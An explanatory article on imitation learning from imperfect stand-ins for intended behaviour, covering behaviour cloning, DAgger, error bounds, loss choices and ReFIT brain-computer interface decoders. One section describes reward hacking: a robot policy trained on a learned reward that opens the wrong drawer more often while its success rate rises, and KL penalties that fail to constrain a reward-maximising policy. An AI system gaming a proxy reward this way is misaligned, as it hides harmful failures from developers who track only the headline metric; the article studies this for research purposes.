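# Learning a policy from an imperfect stand-in for intended behaviour

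## What does it mean to learn from a stand-in for what someone intends?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying examples of what to do in each situation. Engineers use it when they can show the behaviour they want more easily than they can write rules for it or score it. The examples may still differ from what the people in charge of the system want.

Suppose a paralysed person wants to move a cursor across a screen. Electrodes record the person's brain activity, and a program called a decoder turns it into cursor movements. To fit the decoder, engineers need examples of brain activity paired with the movement the person intended. With an able-bodied user, they could record the arm's movement and treat it as the intended one. A paralysed person's arm does not move, and nobody can observe the intention directly, so the engineers guess it. They put a target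 on the screen, ask the person to reach it, and assume that at every instant the person wants the cursor to head for the target. The decoder learns to reproduce those assumed movements. In *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015) recognised this procedure as imitation learning with a computed guess in place of a human demonstrator.

The guess is often reasonable, but a user close to the target may want to brake, and a user whose attention has wandered may want nothing in particular. The training data will still contain a definite movement for both moments.

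### Three policies

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For the cursor, it consists of its position and the latest neural activity. An *action* is what the system does next, such as a small cursor movement. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The *horizon* is the number of successive decisions in one attempt at the task. The *principal* is the person or group whose intention the system should carry out, and *intended behaviour* is what the principal would have the system do in each state. The *expert signal* consists of the actions or labels that the learner copies, whatever their source.

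These definitions give three policies, any two of which may differ. The intended policy gives the movement the user wants in each state. The expert policy generates the expert signal, and in the cursor task it is the rule "head for the target". The learned policy is the one that training produces, in this case the decoder.

Despite the name, the expert need not be good at the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow any policy to be the expert. Textbooks do not always distinguish what a demonstrator does from what the demonstrator meant to do. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses one symbol for both, which is harmless only when the two match. He also points out that they often do not, so even a perfect copy of flawed demonstrations can perform badly.

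The distinction has a simple arithmetic form. Let J be the total cost of a run, judged by what the principal wants. Then

J(learned) − J(intended) = [J(learned) − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(intended)].

The left bracket is the copying error, which more demonstrations, a bigger network or a better algorithm can reduce. The right bracket is the error from what Merel and colleagues call intention mismatch. It stays the same however well the learner copies, until someone changes the signal. The two errors can partly cancel, as when a learner smooths out a demonstrator's tremor.

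### Where expert signals come from

The common sources depart from the intention in different ways.

- Recorded human actions contain human clumsiness. Santana's examples are people who overshoot turns, hesitate, or steer jerkily because the controls are coarse.
- A computed oracle is a procedure that engineers can ask for the right action in any state. It is only as good as its model of what the user wants, and it will be wrong whenever the user has a different goal or has stopped trying.
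- A takeover is a moment when a human supervisor seizes control from the learner to correct it. The resulting data depend on when the supervisor chose to step in, and not only on what the supervisor wanted.
- A planner with extra information may act on facts that the learner cannot see, so that two situations that look identical to the learner carry different labels.
- The outputs of another model carry that model's habits. A stronger model may behave in ways the principal never asked for, and a weaker one adds its own mistakes.

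Signals also differ in how much they reveal about the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, give the example of a car at a crossroads. An ordinary demonstration records only that the expert turned right. A neural network teacher can supply its probability for each action, such as 80% right and 20% left, and the student learns to match those probabilities. They describe the teacher more closely than a single action does, but they may not be closer to what the principal wants, since that depends on the teacher.

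### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use an expert signal is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy from a fixed set of recorded states and expert actions. The expert performs the task repeatedly while a recorder stores the state and the action at each step. Engineers pool these state-action pairs, usually ignoring their order. They then adjust the policy's parameters, a small batch of pairs at a time, to reduce a loss that measures disagreement with the expert. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. For a choice among separate options, it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice. This loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

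Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as raising the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the expert wrote, over thousands of examples, until the model's output resembles the examples.

The loss does not refer to the intended behaviour, so minimising it can produce a bad action even from good demonstrations. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup from people who sometimes grasp the handle and sometimes the rim. Both grasps work, but a policy that averages them may close the robot's gripper somewhere between the handle and the rim.

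Cloning has another weakness, even with perfect demonstrations. The learner trains only on states the expert reached. Once it acts alone, its own actions determine what it sees next, and a small mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached. It has no examples for that state, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

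1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recording, exactly as in cloning.
2. The learner acts with its current policy, and the recorder stores the states it reaches, including the awkward ones.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the learner fits a new policy to the whole collection.
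5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds the learner may be so poor that it mostly visits useless states. DAgger can therefore let the expert act at each step with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β, where β shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, with full expert control in the first round and none afterwards, often worked best.

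DAgger was tested on two video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, a simple linear controller learned to copy a human expert's steering from the screen image. Under cloning, more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller had no examples of what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the controller learned to free itself.

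This approach requires an expert that can answer for any state at any time, which is hard for a person, though easy for a planner. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people are likely to give worse labels when they are not fully in control of the machine, because their inputs seem to take effect late or not at all. Their variant lets the human take over completely, which makes labelling more natural, but the learner no longer gets a label for every state it visits.

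### Why errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that under cloning the guaranteed limit on the damage grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, a run has T steps, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. The chance that a run contains a first mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake the learner may be lost for the rest of the run, at a cost of up to T. Multiplying the two gives

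J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the guarantee allows the learner to fail at every step. This can happen when a learner always errs on step one but would copy the expert perfectly on the other 99. Its average error is 1%, yet every run fails from the start. If each step instead carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake and the learner cannot recover, 63% of runs contain a mistake, and the learner loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average. Under the same assumptions, it loses only about half a step in a 10-step run, so making the run ten times as long makes the loss about seventy times as large.

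For DAgger, the corresponding bound from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell is

J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

plus a constant, given enough rounds. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement matters only if the two disagree at that step, and then it costs at most u; T replacements therefore cost at most uTε. If the expert can repair a slip at a cost of 1, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds one unit of cost instead of a possible 100. If a repair costs 5, it adds five.

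DAgger's saving depends on the task. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again, so DAgger suits a car that drifts within a wide lane but not one on a cliff road. The 1% error is also measured on the expert's states under cloning but on the states the learner itself reaches under DAgger, which may be harder to get right with the same policy class. The quadratic bound is the classical result for cloning, and Foster and colleagues have since shown that a different loss and analysis can remove much of the gap between the two methods.

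Both inequalities measure distance from the expert. If the expert signal in the cursor task is "head for the target", DAgger helps the decoder follow that rule reliably, even when the user wanted to brake.

### Copying a flawed expert and maximising a flawed reward

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to get more of it. The reward is also a stand-in, but its errors affect the policy differently from errors in demonstrations. If a demonstrator does something undesirable 2% of the time, a faithful copy does it about 2% of the time, whereas if a reward is mistakenly high for that behaviour, training pushes the system towards it.

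*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Baseline frequency | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks sensible on typical outputs, since it ranks A above B. A perfect imitator of the baseline has an average quality of 0.74. A perfect maximiser of the proxy always produces C, the worst of the three, which has a quality of 0.4.

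A common method of partial optimisation rewards the system but penalises departures from the baseline. The optimal policy multiplies each output's baseline frequency by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. For the table above, λ = 0.05 raises average quality to 0.86, which is better than imitation. At λ = 0.005, quality drops to 0.55 because C makes up 69% of the output. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern in general terms, with optimising a proxy first improving the true objective and then harming it once the correlation between them breaks down.

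Training on an imperfect stand-in can also increase harmful failures while raising the success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that judged success from camera images. On the physical robot, the initial policy, which had learned without any such reward, opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. After training on the learned reward, it did so in 24.2%. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the problem. Training on the simulator's true record of task completion instead left wrong-drawer failures at 10.0%. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, whereas most other failures achieve little and score low. Optimising the learned reward therefore turned aimless failures into both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

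The penalty for departing from a trusted policy is meant to prevent this. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which becomes very large when the new policy often does what the old one almost never did. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can fail because the trusted policy is usually itself an imitation. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, uncertain in an unfamiliar situation, gives it a probability of 1%. A new policy that copies the imitator, taking the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. The paper proves that, for an idealised imitator in situations without precedent, a policy with nearly maximal reward can have only a small divergence from the imitator.

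Imitation can offer a stronger assurance if the learner may ask for help. The learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator for help. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, there is a provable limit on how likely it is under the imitator, and the requests for help quickly become rarer. The exact method needs too much computation to run, so the result shows only what is possible in principle. The guarantee also covers only events the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause, so the imitator may still copy the demonstrator's regular bad habits.

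Copying also has limits. *What Broke & Why* states that a model that only imitates can at best become as good as its demonstrator, and can learn only what somebody can demonstrate. This is a strong reason to accept a reward, even a flawed one, in tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot produce it themselves.

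## What does the learner end up optimising when the expert signal is wrong?

Experts rarely act the same way every time they face the same situation, so a learner has to summarise what they did, and the training loss determines which summary it learns. When the expert signal is flawed, the choice of loss can matter more than the amount of data.

Suppose a driver comes to the same bend ten times. On four occasions the driver holds the wheel straight, on three turns it by 10°, and on three turns it by 30°. Four common ways of training and using a policy give four different results:

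| Training and use | What the policy reproduces | Result at the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The average action | 12° |
| Absolute error | The median action | 10° |
| Log loss, then sampling | The whole distribution | 0° (40%), 10° (30%), 30° (30%) |
| Log loss, then greedy choice | The most common action | 0° |

The driver never turned the wheel by 12°, but that output minimises squared error because it is the mean of the recorded actions. The average squared distance from an output x to the recorded actions equals their variance plus (x − mean)², and only the second term depends on x. With absolute error, raising the output by one degree adds a degree of error for every recorded action below it and removes one for every action above it, so the loss stops falling at the median, where half the actions lie on each side.

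Log loss, the average of −ln p, suits policies that output probabilities. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimising log loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution and the learner's. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. After training, the policy can *sample*, drawing an action at random according to its probabilities, or make a *greedy choice*, always taking the most probable action.

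The gap between the mean and the median can be large. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process behind the prices forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean.

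To copy the whole distribution, a policy trained with log loss must also be able to represent it. If the policy can only output a single bell curve of fixed width, log loss reduces to squared error, as *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains, and the policy copies the average again.

### Passing an obstacle

An expert drives around an obstacle, passing one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right the other half. Driving straight at the obstacle has an average squared error of 1. Always passing on the left has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Minimising squared error therefore favours the crash. Under absolute error, every path from one metre left to one metre right has the same average loss, so training may produce a policy that hits the obstacle or one that avoids it. A policy that samples from the learned distribution of actions goes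 left or right about as often as the expert does, while a greedy policy always takes whichever side was slightly more common in the data.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) traces the crash to an asymmetry in the loss. Ordinary cloning infinitely penalises giving zero probability to something the expert does, but has no explicit penalty for doing things the expert never does. A policy limited to one bell curve therefore spreads it over both sides and the obstacle in between. Reversing the divergence puts the heavy penalty on actions the expert would avoid, so the policy settles on one side. However, training must then compare the learner's own actions with the expert's, so the learner has to act during training and a fixed recording is no longer enough.

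A task often needs only one good route. Datres and colleagues gave a surgical robot a tissue-grasping task with two valid grasps. A regression policy averaged them and never succeeded, whereas a policy that had collapsed onto a single grasp during training succeeded 85% of the time. Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a network trained on squared error may occasionally settle on one option too, but nothing in the loss makes it do so.

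Policies that model the whole distribution avoid the average but can still fail. Many use a smooth function to turn random numbers into actions, and a smooth function that produces actions on both sides of an obstacle must also produce some that go through the middle. In simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes, Datres and colleagues found that such policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time, while the regression policy never succeeded. A sampling policy must also stick to its choice, since one that samples again every fraction of a second may swing left and right before the car has visibly moved to one side. Predicting a short sequence of actions at once reduces this problem.

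Averaging does not often cause trouble on the usual robot benchmarks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression policies with distribution-modelling ones on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The distribution-modelling policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that demand high precision. On three tasks, the team also averaged 64 samples from such a policy before acting. This lowered performance by only two to four percentage points, whereas a much larger drop would be expected if the samples fell on both sides of an obstacle.

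Regression policies seem to score well on common simulated benchmarks because the demonstrations usually show only one way to act in each situation. Datres and colleagues estimated that five of these benchmarks contain between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct options per situation, compared with up to 2.3 in the tissue-grasping data. A good score on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a regression policy will cope with a task that has two good answers.

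### An expert who is right 70% of the time

Suppose an expert choosing among several options picks the right one 70% of the time in every situation and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. A policy trained with log loss learns to give the right option a probability of 70%. Sampling from the policy reproduces the expert's 30% error rate, but always choosing its most probable option produces no errors, because that option is always the right one.

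Whether a learner repeats an expert's mistakes depends on how they are spread. Suppose one expert is right 70% of the time in every situation, while another is always right in 70% of situations and always wrong in the rest. Their overall scores are the same, but a greedy copy, which always picks the expert's most frequent choice, repeats every mistake only when it copies the second expert. Now suppose an expert is right 40% of the time in every situation. If the other 60% is scattered evenly over six wrong options, the greedy copy is always right. If it all falls on one wrong option, the copy is always wrong and so does worse than the expert.

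With several experts, greedy choice works like a majority vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered experts who all label the same kinds of situation. A model that perfectly minimises log loss then learns the average of their distributions. They proved that sampling from this average cannot outperform the best expert, but greedy choice can. They trained models on online chess games between players rated below a cap, then varied the *temperature*, a setting that leaves the learned probabilities unchanged at 1 and approaches greedy choice near 0. At a temperature near 0, models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, while the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble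 an erratic 2000-rated one. Consistent with this, moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied.

*What Broke & Why* limits imitation to the demonstrator's own level. That limit therefore applies to a faithful copy but not always to a greedy one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the greedy copy's gain to the removal of scattered errors and present no evidence that the models found ideas beyond a human expert.

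When experts' errors are scattered, the most common answer can be right even if most of the experts are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on their writing. It answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable next token, but its accuracy stayed near 20% when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities (temperature 1). Real people often share misconceptions, which can make the most common answer wrong. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could still outdo its sources if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew, because correct statements then outnumbered errors on each subject.

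### Splitting the shortfall

The earlier split between intention mismatch and copying error also applies to these cases, measured in percentage points of success instead of cost. Mismatch is the intended policy's success rate minus the expert's, and copying error is the expert's success rate minus the learned policy's. Each row below is a task with a single decision. The top row assumes that a learner with too little data has reached only 60% success.

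| Case | Mismatch | Copying error | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% expert, sampling copy, too little data | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 70% expert, sampling copy, ample data | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 70% expert, greedy copy, ample data | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| Obstacle, squared error, any amount of data | 0 | 100 | 100 |

More demonstrations from the same expert can reduce only the copying error. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that under log loss this error is at most about

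R ln|Π| / n,

up to a constant factor. Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Twice as many demonstrations halve the limit. The learner closes in on a bad expert as surely as on a good one. The same holds for a noisy expert: according to Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ordinary log-loss cloning guarantees closeness to the noisy expert, not to the clean one behind it.

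More data may not remove the copying error either. In the obstacle case, the error stays at 100 points however much data the learner has, because a policy that outputs one path cannot represent "left or right". The result from Foster and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that the expert is among the policies the learner can choose.

The copying error turns negative when the learner departs from the expert in ways that correct the expert's mistakes. Testing a policy by how often it agrees with the expert can therefore mislead a developer. For example, the greedy copy of the 70% expert disagrees with the expert 30% of the time, and each disagreement is an improvement.

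### Three kinds of intention mismatch

The mismatch term is just one number, and its remedy depends on how the signal departs from the intention. Merel and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A *fixed transformation* changes the intended action by the same rule everywhere, for example by rotating every movement through the same angle.
- *Random noise* scatters the signal unpredictably around the intended action.
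- A *situation-dependent error* is reliable but takes different forms in different states.

If a fixed rotation makes every label in the cursor task point at an angle θ to the left of the target, a policy that copies the labels perfectly follows a spiral, because it takes a new bearing on the target at every moment. Moving at speed v, it approaches the target at only v cos θ. Starting from a distance d, it travels d/cos θ and arrives after d/(v cos θ).

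| Constant heading error | Distance travelled, relative to the direct route |
|---|---|
| 10° | 1.5% more |
| 30° | 15% more |
| 60° | Double |
| 90° | Never arrives; circles the target |

Small errors in direction do little harm because the policy keeps re-aiming. If it aimed once and moved in a straight line, a 30° error would make it miss the target by half the starting distance. But even with re-aiming, if the cursor moves in steps of fixed length s, it stops getting closer at a distance of about s/(2 cos θ). For a 60° error, that is one full step from the target, which matters if the target is small.

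A fixed transformation is also the easiest kind of error to correct, since one good measurement of θ is enough to correct it in every state. A decoder can learn to undo a consistent rotation in the user's intention during training if the labels point correctly at the target, as Merel and colleagues confirmed in simulation.

Errors that vary with the situation are harder to find and fix. Suppose the labels point 10° too far left on one half of the screen and 10° too far right on the other. The error averages zero across the dataset, so a check of the average misses it, and no single rotation corrects both halves. With more data, the policy only learns both errors more exactly. Merel and colleagues doubted that such systematic errors would arise from one movement step to the next, and expected random deviations to be a reasonable model. But the rule "head for the target" can produce one whenever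 the user wants to brake, because the rule is right far from the target and wrong close to it. To correct this error, engineers would need to know what the user wants near the target.

### Noise in the labels and noise in the input

Random noise does little lasting harm if it affects only the labels and averages zero in every state. The average label is still the intended action, and a policy trained with squared error converges on it. If individual labels have a standard deviation of 20° around the intended angle, the average of 100 independent labels for the same state is typically within about 2° of it. Absolute error gives the same answer if the noise is symmetric, but a policy that samples from a learned distribution reproduces the scatter. This applies to single decisions; over a long run, an expert's slips also change which states appear in the data.

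Whether noise averages to zero can depend on what the learner predicts. Suppose an expert steers a cursor 60° to the left of the target half the time and 60° to the right the other half. The average angle is correct, so a policy that predicts angle heads straight for the target. A policy that predicts velocity also heads straight there, but it takes twice as long because the sideways parts cancel and only half the speed remains.

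Noise in what the learner observes has a different effect. Suppose a car has drifted a distance x from the centre of its lane and the expert, who sees x exactly, steers back by an amount bx. The learner's camera reports x + u, where u is independent noise with an average of zero. A straight-line fit by squared error has a slope equal to the covariance of steering and camera reading, divided by the variance of the reading:

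learned response = b × Var(x) / [Var(x) + Var(u)].

When the noise and the signal have equal variance, the learner responds half as strongly as the expert. If the expert removes 20% of the drift at each step, the learner removes 10% on average, and it needs about seven steps to halve a drift that the expert halves in three. More recordings do not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. The weak response is the best straight-line guess from such a noisy reading.

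Better observations help. Averaging ten independent readings cuts the noise variance to a tenth and restores the response to 91% of the expert's. Decoders face this problem because their input is noisy neural activity. In the simulations by Merel and colleagues, each neuron carried roughly as much noise as signal, so a decoder relying on a single neuron would produce sluggish movements.

A skilful expert can make the shrinkage worse. Suppose a good driver's drifts have a standard deviation of only 5 cm, while the camera noise has one of 10 cm. The signal variance is 25 and the noise variance is 100, so the cloned policy responds with 25/125, or 20%, of the expert's strength. This weaker response lets the car drift further. If the drifts then have a standard deviation of 20 cm, the best response is 400/500, or 80% of the expert's. Cloning stays at 20% because it never trains on the states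 its policy reaches, while DAgger collects labels for them, which pulls the response upwards.

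## How is a decoder trained when the intended movement cannot be observed?

Engineers usually train a cursor decoder by letting the user steer with a rough first version and then correcting the recording. The recording contains the cursor's position, the target's position and the neural activity at every moment. The engineers replace the velocity the decoder produced with the velocity they think the user wanted, then fit a new decoder to the corrected data.

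### The ReFIT procedure

The best-known version is ReFIT, short for "recalibrated feedback intention-trained", which Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, tested on two rhesus monkeys with electrodes in the motor cortex. The decoder was a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. It predicts the cursor's next velocity from the current one, then adjusts the prediction to fit the latest neural activity. Training went as follows:

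1. The monkey moved a cursor to targets with its arm, and the engineers fitted a first decoder to the arm movements and the neural activity.
2. The monkey steered the cursor through this decoder, while a recorder stored the cursor's position, the decoded velocity and the neural activity.
3. The engineers rotated each decoded velocity to point at the target and left its speed unchanged.
4. Wherever the cursor was inside the target, they set the velocity to zero, because the monkey had to hold still there for half a second to earn its reward.
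5. They fitted a second decoder to the corrected velocities and the neural activity from step 2.

If x is the cursor's position, g the target's position and v the decoded velocity, the label is

|v| × (g − x) / |g − x| outside the target, and 0 inside it.

Suppose the cursor moved 3 cm/s to the right and 4 cm/s upwards while the target lay directly to the right. Its speed was 5 cm/s, so the label is 5 cm/s to the right.

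This rule improves on "head for the target" because it includes examples of a user who wants to stay still. Gilja and colleagues found that these zero-speed labels improved control on their own. The labels still don't include gradual braking, because they keep the decoder's own speed up to the edge of the target and then drop straight to zero.

The final decoder at least halved the time the monkeys needed to acquire a target, compared with a standard Kalman filter that decoded velocity. By the same measure, it performed 75% to 85% as well as the monkeys' own arms. Much of the gain came from better stopping. With the standard decoder, the cursor took only modestly longer to first touch the target, but it often overshot and needed several passes to settle.

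The ReFIT decoder also worked in tasks it had not been trained on. When targets could appear anywhere on the screen, one monkey acquired them in 0.71 seconds on average, compared with 0.52 seconds with its arm. In another task, a barrier sometimes blocked the direct path. The monkey succeeded on 75% of trials with ReFIT and 77% with its arm, but could not do the task with the standard decoder.

In the barrier task, the monkey could steer the cursor around an obstacle even though every training label had pointed straight at the target when the cursor was outside it. The decoder has no information about the target, so it cannot learn to head for it. It can only learn which patterns of neural activity tend to occur when the target lies in a given direction. If the user later wants to take a curved path, the neural activity changes and the cursor follows. Wrong labels therefore do harm by distorting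 the link between neural activity and movement, not by teaching the decoder to go straight.

A paralysed user cannot supply the arm movements in step 1. To simulate this, Gilja and colleagues restrained both of the monkeys' arms and showed them a recording of a cursor moving to targets. They fitted the first decoder to the neural activity recorded while the monkeys watched, then continued as before. The final decoder performed about as well as one that started from arm movements.

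People with paralysis have since used the method. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, two participants moved the cursor with ReFIT decoders, while a third used a different decoder that also learned from recordings of its own use. Training can be quick. In *Rapid calibration of an intracortical brain computer interface*, three people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) reached their best performance within three minutes of starting. But users often have to repeat the training every day because the recorded signals drift, as *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* notes.

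### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

Gilja and colleagues changed the decoding algorithm as well as the training labels, so the halved acquisition time in the original comparison cannot be attributed to the corrected labels alone. Neural activity varies with both the cursor's position and the intended velocity. Their decoder treated the displayed position as known and removed its expected influence before estimating the velocity.

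Other studies support a benefit from ReFIT as a whole. Vaskov, Irwin and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter*, applied it to finger movements in two monkeys. Each decoder controlled only the bending and straightening of one group of fingers, so "rotating" a velocity could only mean reversing it when it pointed away from the target. ReFIT raised the bit rate, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, by 31.0% and 35.2% over a standard Kalman filter. *Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces* found that training in one stage or two gave comparable performance as long as the engineers used estimated intentions, so the second round of steering added little in that setting.

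Restricting what the decoder can output may matter more than correcting its labels. *Less is more* (Alcolea, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested four decoders on 48 able-bodied people. A glove measured each participant's finger movements, and a neural network converted them into artificial neural activity for the decoder. Participants hit 26% of targets with a standard Kalman filter, 39% with ReFIT, and 93% with a decoder that chose among nine preset velocities (four directions at two speeds, plus stop). Limiting the decoder to a few velocities removes much of the jitter and makes it easy to stop. Preset velocities also worked better with real neural activity from a monkey with implanted electrodes, which succeeded on 61% of trials, compared with 37% when the decoder could output any velocity.

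### The decoder as a policy

ReFIT corrects the decoder once. *Closed-loop decoder adaptation* is the general name for methods that refit a decoder using data from its own operation, often many times over. Merel and colleagues showed that these methods are versions of DAgger. The parts correspond as follows:

| Imitation learning | Brain-computer interface |
|---|---|
| Policy | Decoder |
| State | Neural activity, and the current position of the cursor or arm |
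| Action | The next movement of the cursor or arm |
| Expert | An *intention oracle*, which computes the movement the user presumably wants |

ReFIT's rotated velocities are one choice of intention oracle, and a computer can produce such labels for every state without any effort from the user.

The oracle has access to the goal, but the decoder gets information about it only through the user's neural activity. Because that activity is noisy, even the best possible decoder's output will sometimes differ from the oracle's.

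The training loop follows DAgger, with one reach per round. It starts from a decoder that is stable but may be poor. The user steers towards a randomly chosen goal until the cursor arrives or time runs out. The oracle labels every time step, and the engineers update the decoder before the next reach.

In early rounds, the oracle can help steer the cursor. The cursor's movement is then β times the oracle's output plus (1 − β) times the decoder's, a blend that researchers in this field call *assisted decoding*. The original DAgger instead uses β as the probability that the expert takes the whole step. Assistance can make a bad first decoder less frustrating, and it keeps the cursor in parts of the screen that matter for the task. Merel and colleagues hardly used it in their simulations, giving the oracle full control at the start and none afterwards.

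### Three ways to update the decoder

The loop leaves open how the decoder should change after each reach. Merel and colleagues compared three rules, each of which resembles an existing method for training decoders:

- A *gradient step* moves the decoder's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the newest reach, which the method then discards.
- A *moving average* fits a fresh decoder to the newest data alone and blends it with the old one: new decoder = (1 − λ) × old decoder + λ × fresh fit.
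- *Refitting on all data* finds the decoder that minimises the error over every reach so far. The original DAgger does this.

They judged the rules by *regret*, which after K reaches is the total error of the decoders the user steered with minus the total error of the best single decoder on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average regret per reach shrinks towards zero. The preprint by Merel and colleagues gives the following rates for a linear decoder with squared error. The two columns on the right show the average regret per reach with all constants set to 1, so they illustrate how fast it falls but don't predict its size.

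| Update rule | Growth of total regret | Average after 100 reaches | Average after 10,000 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | √K | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Moving average | K | 1 | 1 |
| Refitting on all data | log K | 0.046 | 0.0009 |

The moving average keeps fluctuating because it gives older fits less and less weight. If the fits from separate reaches had independent errors, the blended decoder would eventually have λ/(2 − λ) times the error variance of a single fit. For λ = 0.1 that is about a nineteenth, the same as averaging the fits from 19 reaches. For λ = 0.9, the value in the simulations, it is equivalent to averaging only about 1.2. A smaller λ should therefore be more accurate in the long run, but Merel and colleagues found that it made learning less stable.

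Forgetting old data is useful if they have become misleading, for example because the user was distracted for a while or the neurons have changed. SmoothBatch, an existing method that does this, updates the decoder about once every 90 seconds. When the neurons are stable, refitting on all the data makes better use of scarce recordings, and a computer can refit quickly on a few minutes of them. Gradient steps can also achieve log K under stricter conditions, but only with a well-chosen step size, because learning diverges if the steps are too large and is needlessly slow if they are too small.

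The simulations gave the same ranking. A simulated user steered a cursor in three dimensions with ten neurons. After one reach, the decoder moved the cursor almost at random, and after about twenty, it moved the cursor more or less directly to the target. Refitting on all data worked best and the moving average worst, although Merel and colleagues had tuned the gradient method's step size by hand.

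The error was summed over each reach instead of averaged per time step, because the average can hide how slow a decoder is. The moving-average decoder favoured small movements, so it reached its targets late, and its error per step did not fully reflect the delay.

Like the earlier bounds for cloning and DAgger, regret measures agreement with the oracle and not with what the user wants.

### An oracle for a whole arm

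Rotating a velocity towards the target works for a cursor but not for an arm. Many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place, and the effect of bending one joint depends on the angles of the others, so no single direction of elbow movement is "towards the target".

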